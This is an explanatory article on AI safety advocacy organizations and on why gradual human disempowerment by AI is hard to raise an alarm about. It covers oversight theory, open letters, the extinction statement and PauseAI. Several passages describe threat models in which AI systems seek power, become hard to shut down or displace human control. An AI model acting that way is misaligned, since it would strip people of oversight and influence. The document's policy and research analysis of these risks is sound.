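# AI safety advocacy organizations and their capacity to warn about gradual disempowerment

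## What it takes to raise an alarm about a slow harm

AI safety advocacy organizations try to persuade the public and lawmakers that advanced AI could do great harm and that governments should restrain its development. Among the best known are the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that has organized open letters on AI since 2015; the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco; PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023; and ControlAI, which began in London and lobbies legislators. Most of their warnings have been about acute catastrophes, meaning sudden, identifiable disasters such as a mass-casualty attack or an abrupt AI takeover.

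Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces human participation in them. Firms, government offices and private people each hand over a little more work and a few more decisions because AI does them better or more cheaply. Institutions that served people largely because they needed people's labor then lose that reason to serve them. This process doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated betrayal by AI systems, so it has no clear aggressor or date, unlike a takeover as people usually picture it. Living standards could rise for much of the way, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the end state to be global and permanent, and think it could plausibly include human extinction.

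Gradual disempowerment is hard to warn about, and the difficulty is older than AI. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have studied two parts of this problem: why people who share an interest so often fail to defend it, and how legislators learn that something is going wrong.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives the standard account of how legislators learn of trouble, focusing on the US Congress and the federal agencies it supervises. In police-patrol oversight, officials routinely look for problems themselves by reading agency documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field visits and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, lawmakers rely on affected citizens and organized groups to complain when something goes wrong. (The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "fire alarm" differently, for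 a signal that makes it socially acceptable to react to a danger.) Congress does most of its work in fire-alarm oversight in advance. As *Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik, 2020) sets out the argument, Congress gives outsiders access to information and standing to challenge agencies in court, and makes it easier for them to act together.

Legislators prefer alarms to patrols because they want to be reelected. A patrol uses staff time on programs that mostly work and that no voter has asked about. An alarm comes from a constituent who has already found the problem, and the member who fixes it can claim the credit. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded from this that Congress had not neglected its duty to supervise agencies, and that agencies answered to it in a thoroughly democratic way.

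Later evidence gives more support to the claim that Congress prefers to wait for alarms than to optimism about how well this works. Kamarck (2016), in *A Congressional Oversight Office*, reports that House committees other than appropriations held 782 oversight hearings in the first half of 1983 and only 287 in the same months of 1997. In 2016, about 7,200 people worked in members' own offices, while the executive branch had some 2.7 million civilians and nearly 1.5 million military personnel. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) stress that committees do spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, but find that they do so in bursts, under divided government and just after one party takes full control, when committees review what the previous president's agencies did. Kamarck finds almost none of what she calls prospective oversight, which could catch a problem before it becomes a crisis.

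That gap matters because hearings seem to have some effect. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein assembled a dataset of more than 14,000 agency "infractions" and found that those that received a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that didn't. So it matters which harms get hearings, and committees that wait for complaints will hold them on the harms that people can feel.

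Slow harms can often be caught only by routine monitoring. In March 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the average time to complete a veteran's benefits claim had risen from 161 days in fiscal year 2009 to 260 days in fiscal year 2012. An auditor with several years of records could see this trend, but an individual veteran knew only that the wait was long.

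McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about government agencies, while AI developers are mostly private companies. The same reasoning applies to companies, but fewer mechanisms support it. A US citizen can demand documents from an agency under freedom-of-information law but has no such general right against a company.

### Why large groups stay quiet

Fire-alarm oversight also assumes that the people who suffer a harm will complain about it. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965) gives the classic reason to doubt this. Suppose a measure is worth $100 million to its beneficiaries, and a campaign to win it costs $1 million. If ten firms share the benefit equally, each gains $10 million, so any one of them could pay for the entire campaign and still profit. If a million households share it, each gains $100. No household will pay for the campaign, and a self-interested one will not even send in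 $20, because its contribution makes no visible difference and it would share any benefit without contributing. In general, even when all N members of a group agree about the goal and would benefit equally, a member has reason to act alone only if the total benefit divided by N exceeds the cost of acting.

Olson ends the book with the "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence: migrant farm workers, taxpayers, consumers, and the multitudes with an interest in peace. Large groups that do organize usually have selective incentives, his term for rewards or penalties that apply to individual members. A union can make membership a condition of the job, and a medical association can offer journals, referrals and insurance. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Collective action* (2008), he adds that these incentives are hardest to arrange for people lower in the social order. The unemployed cannot make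 membership a condition of employment, and they have no workplace where they can gather. If AI did push many people out of work, it would also dissolve the organizations best placed to object, and Kulveit and colleagues do expect unions to lose leverage.

In a footnote, Olson observed that members of a utopian movement may expect a benefit so large that even a minute share of it, or a tiny increase in its probability, makes joining worthwhile. He doubted that this was the best way to explain such movements. Still, people who think their donation to an AI safety group makes human extinction slightly less likely are in much the same position, which may help explain why volunteers gathered around the extinction warning at all.

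A diffuse harm is spread so thinly over people or time that few victims can identify it or have reason to organize against it. A harm spread over time as well as over many people is even harder to organize against. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on the website of the Princeton political scientist Charles Cameron, gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who cannot form a lobby because they do not yet know who they are.

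Laws that help everyone a little at the expense of a few well-organized industries sometimes pass, though by Olson's logic they hardly ever should. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson called this situation entrepreneurial politics. The name refers to the policy entrepreneur, someone who puts time and reputation into a cause and may find it worthwhile to organize people who would not have organized themselves. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) summarizes Wilson's full scheme, which sorts regulation by who gains and who bears the costs. Entrepreneurial politics combines widespread benefits with concentrated costs. The reverse is client politics, as with a tax loophole. Where both benefits and costs are concentrated, interest groups fight each other, and where both are widespread, the outcome depends on broad majorities. A law restraining a handful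 of AI companies for the sake of everyone else fits the description of entrepreneurial politics fairly well.

Wilson's scheme fits only if people know who will gain and who will lose. The legal scholar Peter Schuck asked what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, a question DeLong relays and calls crucial. Much of the argument about AI involves this uncertainty. A worker who may lose a career to AI, or may get a better one, does not know which side to join.

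A group can feel strongly about an issue without being organized. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* defines a politically organized group as one that understands its interests, can turn them into a practical program, can act together, and can reward or punish politicians. The National Rifle Association meets all four criteria, and Congress has repeatedly rejected background checks at gun shows even though about 80% of Americans favored them. Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest camp against bank bailouts and inequality, had passionate members but no agreed demands, and according to the chapter it had no discernible effect on public policy.

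### Five conditions for a working alarm

Together, these arguments imply five conditions that an alarm has to meet before it can change anything. None of the sources above lists them together, and nobody has tested them as a set. They are a way to compare campaigns.

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone ties it to a cause, so that there is a person, product or practice to complain about.
3. The people complaining have an organization that can keep going after the first burst of anger.
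4. Officials, and usually voters, believe them.
5. They can name an official who has a remedy, or who could get one.

An alarm-raiser here is an organized group that notices a harm and brings it to officials who can act. The first three conditions come fairly directly from theories of oversight and collective action. Belief and remedy need more explanation, because a widely heard alarm can still fail if officials don't believe it or have no remedy.

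*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) gives the fullest treatment of whether an alarm will be believed. It calls those who raise alarms "sentinels" and examines what happens when a sentinel has interests of its own. Such a sentinel may report only the errors that hurt it. Students complain to a professor about an unexpectedly low grade from a teaching assistant but never about an unexpectedly high one, so the professor hears about errors in only one direction. A sentinel may also raise alarms too readily. In research the paper cites on the courts, a dissenting appeals judge can alert the Supreme Court that colleagues have strayed from its doctrine, but a judge with extreme views also dissents over small deviations, and the Supreme Court may learn to ignore the signal. The paper's main conclusion is that alarms from election challengers can inform voters very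 well, provided that voters can verify the information with almost no effort. If they can't, opponents will call it fake, and many voters will disregard it.

That standard is hard for any warning about the future to meet. A group that predicts a harm ten years out asks its audience to trust a forecast, and its opponents can point out that the group uses the forecast to raise money. The suggestion of self-interest may be unfair, but a busy legislator has little time to check.

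In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler (2008) argue that members of Congress respond to alarms because lobbyists help them do so. Most members lack the expertise and staff time to challenge an agency, and voters seldom trace the result back to the member who brought it about. Lobbyists look for legislators who already agree with them and make it easier for them to act by providing research, draft letters and hearing questions. An alarm-raiser therefore has to help a friendly official respond as well as raise the alarm, and that help calls for paid experts more than for a crowd.

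### A chemical spill and a smog rule

A sudden chemical spill can meet all five conditions almost without anyone's effort. Suppose a storage tank bursts upstream of a town's water intake. Residents smell the chemical in their tap water the same evening. The tank stands on a company's land, so few people dispute the cause. Several thousand people in one place share a serious grievance, and they already have a mayor, a water utility and a local newspaper. A laboratory can test a water sample within days, so doubters can easily check the claim. The state environmental agency can order a cleanup, and a legislator who introduces a tank-inspection bill can expect thanks for it.

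Raising an alarm about smog and soot was harder. In late 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed stricter national limits on ground-level ozone and particulate matter, and President Clinton approved them in June 1997. Hall and Miler interviewed lobbyists who had worked on the fight. Even noticing the harm took medical research, since a child with asthma cannot tell which attacks were caused by polluted air. The sources included steelworks, power plants, mines, factories and transport, so no single culprit stood out. The patients did not organize, and public health and environmental groups acted for them, much as Wilson's account would suggest. To judge whether the harm was real, legislators depended on medical experts, whose testimony about whole populations they could not check the way a town checks its tap water.

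The fifth condition was the strong one. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air standards every five years, so the agency was already responsible for looking for this harm, and it had the power to remedy it by lowering the limit. The scheduled review was a kind of patrol, and it did much of what an alarm would otherwise have had to do. Grassroots campaigning began in earnest only after the agency had issued the rule.

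The industries that faced the costs could also complain to Congress. Lobbyists on both sides got friendly legislators to step in, but Hall and Miler found that private interests had the advantage, and that it did not come from their campaign contributions. They caution that one case is not conclusive. Still, it suggests that an alarm system open to everyone will tend to favor whoever can best afford to staff it.

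A sudden event can sometimes build support for action against a slow harm. The collection of personal data online is a very diffuse harm, and before 2013 the European Union's proposed data protection law, the GDPR, seemed close to failing. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents on mass surveillance. Viviane Reding, the European commissioner behind the proposal, promoted it as Europe's answer to the scandal, and the following March the European Parliament passed it with only ten members voting against, as *Prospect* magazine recounts in an article on the work of the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee. The Niskanen Center interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* presents their book's argument that scandals act as focal events, mobilizing an opinion that people already held weakly and so getting around Olson's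 collective action problem for a while. The timing in Europe was also fortunate because Reding had a draft law ready when the scandal broke.

Groups warning about gradual disempowerment have less to start from than the soot campaign did, when the EPA had measurements and a legal duty to review them. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues were still calling for attempts to estimate how far disempowerment had gone.

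### What the organizations do

AI safety groups differ in which of the five conditions they work on. They are easier to sort by activity than by belief, though several do more than one kind of work.

Organizations publish expert statements mainly to be believed. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety both collect signatures from scientists and other prominent people on short texts, so that readers who cannot judge the technical case can see who accepts it. The Center's 2023 statement on extinction was one sentence long.

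Legislative lobbying aims to secure a remedy. ControlAI briefs members of parliament in Britain and has since begun similar work in other countries. Encode, a US group founded by students, promotes state and federal bills. This activity is the closest to what Hall and Miler describe, and lobbyists need a text to offer when a legislator asks what to do.

Street protest shows that some people care enough to turn up. PauseAI holds demonstrations and calls for an international halt to the training of the most powerful systems. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, has gone further and blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Protest can bring strangers together into an organization, but Occupy showed that it doesn't always do so.

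Public education tries to help people notice a harm and understand its cause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, turned from technical research toward public communication, and its leaders published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. This kind of education has to convey in words the evidence of harm that residents downstream of a spill get from their own tap water.

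Election spending is the newest of the five activities. Former congressmen Chris Stewart and Brad Carson launched Public First in 2025. It backs candidates who favor AI safeguards through affiliated super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. US tax law bars charities from supporting candidates and limits how much they may lobby, so groups that want to do either usually need a separate organization. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, has the Center for AI Safety Action Fund for its political work.

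## From expert letters to the extinction statement, 2015 to 2023

Expert statements are the oldest of these activities, and the first famous one barely reads as a warning. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter of about 450 words, the signatories recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial," so that AI systems do what people want. They thought AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and they referred to AI's dangers only as "potential pitfalls." They did not mention extinction or ask governments to do anything.

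The letter grew out of a private conference that the Institute held for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and risk specialists. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. The Institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), listed coverage in 13 outlets, including the BBC and CNBC. The public therefore heard about the letter, but it contained nothing for ordinary readers to act on.

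The letter's mild wording made it easy to agree with. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The three later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. By 2023 they no longer agreed on whether AI endangered humanity.

Slow harms were part of the discussion even then. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay explaining the letter, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) asked what would happen "when swathes of the labour market become automated." The research agenda attached to the letter listed AI's economic impact among its short-term priorities. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who then directed the Cambridge center, reported that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away. On that timetable it made sense to fund research first and leave politics for later. He wrote that the public needed to be represented in the decisions,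 but few advocates acted on that for the next eight years.

### Why advocates avoided the public

Some people in AI safety feared that publicity would make the danger worse. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a critical 2026 retrospective, says the field excluded the public "by design," partly because attention might set off a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The fear had some basis. *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, brought the idea of extinction by AI to a general audience, and according to Transformer it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

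Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected the reasons that people worried about extinction gave for not trying to slow AI down. They argued that a slowdown in the United States would hand the lead to less careful countries, and that criticism would mostly discourage the most careful companies. Many researchers at those companies were also friends of the safety community, and their goodwill seemed valuable. Persuading AI professors seemed nearly impossible, and persuading the public seemed even harder. They also doubted that regulators could understand a technology that did not exist yet.

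Grace also suspected less respectable motives. She thought that people who love technology dislike sounding like Luddites, and that some hoped advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives. The phrase "slowing down AI" also made people think of sabotage or terrorism, though it could mean ordinary measures such as lobbying companies to agree on when to hold back a product. She agreed with another writer that the subject had become a "quasi-taboo."

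She thought many of these reasons were at least partly wrong. Societies have held back human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research out of caution, often without a global treaty. She also pointed to a double standard. The same community had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet it dismissed political coordination as too ambitious to consider.

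David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction risk had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. He had entered the field hoping to learn why experts weren't worried about the risk, and found that almost nobody had thought about it.

Before 2023, the people who thought they had noticed a danger mostly told each other, and legislators heard very little from them.

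### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm would come

In an October 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to people who proposed to start work on safety once artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was visibly close. He argued that waiting for a better moment was a mistake because none would come. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had co-founded, announced the essay to its supporters in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

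Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking the reactions of others who are also trying to look calm.

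A fire alarm breaks this deadlock, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. It works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky claimed that nothing short of a working AGI would have this effect. He expected there to be warning signs, but thought people could always argue about what they meant.

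He gave several reasons. Inventors themselves misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Outsiders do worse because they don't know what the leading project knows, and the date of a breakthrough depends on that knowledge. Researchers also tend to judge the distance by how hard their work feels with current tools, though work at the frontier always feels hard.

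He also doubted that experts' forecasts came from any real model of progress. In a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, those asked when all occupations could be automated gave a 50% chance of it happening within 121 years, while those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years. A reader of the essay suggested a less damning explanation, that the first group had just estimated dates for a series of increasingly difficult jobs and may have pushed the last answer later to stay consistent.

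ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was the first serious test of this argument. Yudkowsky had written that one thing that would convince leading researchers was an AI that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation." Millions of people now had one, and the experts split much as he had predicted. Hinton, who had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, changed his mind and left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. LeCun was not persuaded, and experts still had no agreed sign that the danger was near.

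The argument was less accurate about whether people would feel able to speak. Yudkowsky had expected any general panic to come from something like a Hollywood film and to focus on trivial dangers. He allowed that respected figures might make the subject more acceptable, as Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell already had. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, many more did so through two public statements. They warned of the danger he cared about without first agreeing on how close it was.

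### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce.

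The signatories also wanted developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and large computing clusters, and marks to identify AI-made content. They asked for auditing, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. Last, they asked for institutions to cope with the "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy)" that AI would cause.

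In four central questions, the letter's signatories asked whether to let machines fill "our information channels with propaganda and untruth," to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones," to create minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us," and to risk "loss of control of our civilization." None of these dangers requires a sudden disaster. Together, the questions about jobs, obsolescence and control come close to describing gradual disempowerment, two years before Kulveit and colleagues published their description of it. The letter's next line adds the political complaint that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

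The six-month halt to training that the letter requested was poorly suited to these dangers. It would have delayed the next generation of models, but it would not have stopped employers from replacing staff with the current one. The letter also proposed institutions to deal with economic and political disruption, which came closer to the problem, but it did not specify who would set them up or what powers they would have.

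By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signers included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political theorist Danielle Allen and Andrew Yang, who had warned about automation when he ran for president. Few people from the leading labs signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

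The people on this broad list signed for a range of reasons. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, contacted the first hundred signatories and interviewed those who agreed to talk for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few of them feared that AI would soon threaten humanity's existence. Many worried more about how fast the companies were competing, and many did not expect a pause. The interviewees may differ from those who did not respond, and early signatories may not represent the thousands who followed. Still, a good share of the signatories had reasons other than the fear of doom that newspapers emphasized.

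No leading lab paused. In 2025 the Institute would go further and gather signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Twenty-two words about extinction

On May 30, 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety released a signed, one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

More than 350 people initially signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among them, along with the researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook and professors from Chinese universities. The heads of the three leading labs also signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution after hoaxers added LeCun and others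 to the pause letter. Nobody in Meta's leadership signed, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that Musk and Wozniak were missing too.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that the statement was kept short to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but disagreed about the particular risks or what to do about them (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). Each added demand would have given someone a reason not to sign, and Hendrycks said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

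Hendrycks also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. He said many people in the field wrongly believed that only a handful of colleagues were worried. This is the situation in Latané and Darley's smoky room, and the organizers tried to fix it directly. According to the statement's preamble, reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it "difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks," and the statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. That purpose closely resembles the reasoning in Yudkowsky's essay. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, its announcement to the effective altruism community, the Center said it hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss in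 politics without seeming extreme.

The Center tried to create the alarm that Yudkowsky had said no event would provide, and it partly succeeded. After May 2023, a researcher or minister who mentioned extinction could cite Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the companies. But a fire alarm also tells people to leave the building, and they know where the exits are. One reader had commented under Yudkowsky's essay that people respond to alarms partly because they have practiced since childhood. The signatories of the extinction statement had not agreed on what to do about the risk, and the organizers had got their signatures by not asking them to.

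The extinction statement's wording had other drawbacks. The pause letter blamed companies for an "out-of-control race" and objected to tech leaders deciding for everyone. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could hardly have signed that letter, but they could sign a sentence that blamed nobody. Of the five conditions for a working alarm, the statement helped most with belief. It didn't identify a cause that people could complain about or an official who could provide a remedy.

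The extinction statement also dropped the questions about work and human obsolescence. Extinction could in principle happen slowly, for instance through gradual disempowerment. But the statement compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, which are both acute catastrophes, and it is hard to read it without picturing something similar.

The organizers were concerned about more than the extinction risk named in their one-sentence statement. In the press release, Hendrycks listed "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as immediate risks that people were already grappling with, and extinction as an additional risk. Bova reported in *Entrepreneur* that Hendrycks had warned in an email that people's growing dependence on AI could make the systems hard to shut down.

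The fullest version came a week later in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, which borrows an argument from evolutionary biology. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates as a result. The newsletter applies this to AI with the example of social media companies, which kept the recommendation algorithms that held people's attention best, so each generation became more addictive. It argues that competition will likewise push companies toward systems that replace human workers, even if society would be better off with systems that make workers more productive. It concludes that selection will favor AIs that "disempower human beings." Kulveit and colleagues start from much the same competitive pressure, but the newsletter also predicts that selection will reward AI systems that seek power.

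In spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute described a slow loss of human control in its pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety did so in the material around its extinction statement. This is hard to reconcile with the common claim that advocates spoke only of sudden catastrophe. The claim does fit the extinction statement itself fairly well, and that statement became the better-known text.

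### Hearings and a summit

Governments took up AI safety quickly in 2023, but the dates only partly support crediting the letters. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris in early May, and Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on May 16. Both events came after the pause letter but before the extinction statement.

The Center's newsletter cites two signs that policymakers were paying attention. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, was plainly responding to the statement when he shared it and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this." The other sign is a change of tone at the White House, which came a week before the statement. The press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction in March, but on May 23 the White House published a new national plan for AI research that called for work on the "existential risk" from AGI.

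It is harder to tell whether the statement led to the first international AI Safety Summit. Sunak announced the summit in early June, and in November representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park and endorsed a declaration that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm." The announcement came after the statement, but Sunak had already met the heads of the same three labs on May 24, and the official account of that meeting listed existential threats among the topics. ChatGPT had alarmed officials directly, GPT-4 had followed in March, and the companies were asking for some regulation. Any of these could have led to a summit without a letter.

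The letters' influence is easier to trace through people. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, became chair of the British government's AI taskforce in June 2023, which later turned into the UK's AI Safety Institute. In July, Bengio and Russell, who had signed both texts, testified to the Senate alongside Amodei. This resembles the expert help that lobbyists gave friendly legislators in Hall and Miler's study, but officials might have listened to these experts even without the letters.

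The May 16 hearing also showed that a politician can take a warning about extinction to be about a slower harm. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, read out an old line of Altman's calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, "which is really my biggest nightmare in the long term." Altman answered the question about jobs. At least one senator was therefore receptive to a warning about jobs two weeks before the extinction statement, which did not mention them.

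### What people searched for

The wider public took less notice. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) plots Google searches over the period of the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots, especially the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family sued OpenAI.

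Google Trends is a rough measure. It reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so one large spike can make everything before it look flat. People frightened by the statement might also have searched for other terms, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" or "is AI dangerous." Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative because search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilization. Several of them work for groups that want campaigns to lead with other harms, and their message tests favor messages about jobs and children.

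Polls show that the extinction message had reached people without making AI a high priority for them. The Center's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatened humanity's future, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI stayed at around 60% in various polls. In June 2025, however, the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

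This shouldn't be counted entirely as a failure of the statement, because the Center wrote it for experts and officials. The search data are a better test of the larger hope that prominent scientists could start a public movement by announcing the danger, and they suggest that this didn't happen. A named victim, a product and a company to hold responsible did lead people to look up regulation, but these are the hardest things to provide when warning about gradual disempowerment.

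### The distraction charge

Many researchers who studied the existing harms of AI thought that talk of extinction was itself harmful. The pause letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, as evidence. Within days Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, published a rebuttal. They accused the signatories of dwelling on an imagined future and ignoring present harms such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, synthetic media, and the concentration of power. In June a *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made a similar complaint.

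Critics argued that attention is limited, so the time legislators and readers spend on extinction leaves them less for bias and surveillance. They added that companies benefit from this shift, because a firm that warns of a hypothetical superintelligence appears responsible and faces fewer questions about the product it sells today.

The Center replied in its newsletter that the two sets of problems share remedies. One example was legal liability, which the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had proposed. Making developers pay for the damage their systems do would cover both copyright infringement and AI assistance in making chemical weapons. AI Now also wanted people to be able to override automated decisions, which the Center argued would help against AI agents pursuing their own goals. This is a fair point about policy, but it doesn't address whether the public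 can worry about both sets of problems at once.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested that in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that, depending on their group, presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society such as bias and misinformation, or stressed its benefits. Participants then rated how much various risks concerned them.

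The catastrophe headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophic risks without lowering their concern about immediate harms, which counts against the charge that such warnings distract individual readers. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms than about the existential risks, whichever headlines they had read.

The result held across three experiments, and with samples this large, a sizable distraction effect would have been difficult to miss. But the experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, not after years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also did not set out to test a warning about gradual disempowerment. Such a warning fits awkwardly into their comparison because, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, gradual disempowerment has already begun, but its worst consequences are far off.

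The experiments also don't settle the part of the charge that concerns officials. Covering two concerns fully is harder for a summit than worrying about both is for a reader, and critics of the Bletchley Park summit thought its organizers had chosen the wrong one. Just before it opened, more than 100 unions, charities and campaigners wrote to Sunak that the event had marginalized the people and workers AI affected most, including people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm's decision.

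## PauseAI and street protest, 2023 to 2026

Protest movements depend on members of the public giving up their time, unlike the open letters, which relied on prominent signatories. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement. He had worried about AI since reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he put his job as head of a software firm on hold.

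PauseAI's list of its protests begins with a demonstration at Google DeepMind's London office from May 19 to 22, 2023. On May 23, five people protested outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. The organizers of both protests wanted governments to hold a summit on pausing AI. The British government held an AI safety summit that November, and PauseAI protested outside it because it did not offer a pause.

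### A federation on a small budget

PauseAI is a federation of national chapters. PauseAI Global gives new chapters their initial funding and coordinates work across countries, while PauseAI US is fully independent. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, gives the fullest account of a chapter's finances in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026). He puts the chapter's total cost at about £100,000 a year, all of it paid until then by PauseAI Global. That support was due to end in mid-2026, and Miller had not secured any funding beyond it.

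The chapter had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. Those numbers are small for a national campaign, but more than 60 British politicians signed the open letter it published accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The chapter also helped organize a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, and Miller believes three members used its notes in their speeches. One of them later proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill at the chapter's suggestion. Hall and Miler found that friendly legislators rely on this kind of help, which depended more on having a few well-prepared people than on drawing a crowd.

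### What PauseAI asks for

In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The halt would be permanent if nobody ever found a way to make such systems safe. All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty creating an international AI safety agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would need the agency's approval before starting large training runs and before releasing new models. Inspectors could check compliance by tracking AI chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centers.

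PauseAI (2025) dropped the comparison with GPT-4 and asked for a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems." A system counts as general if it meets any one of three tests:

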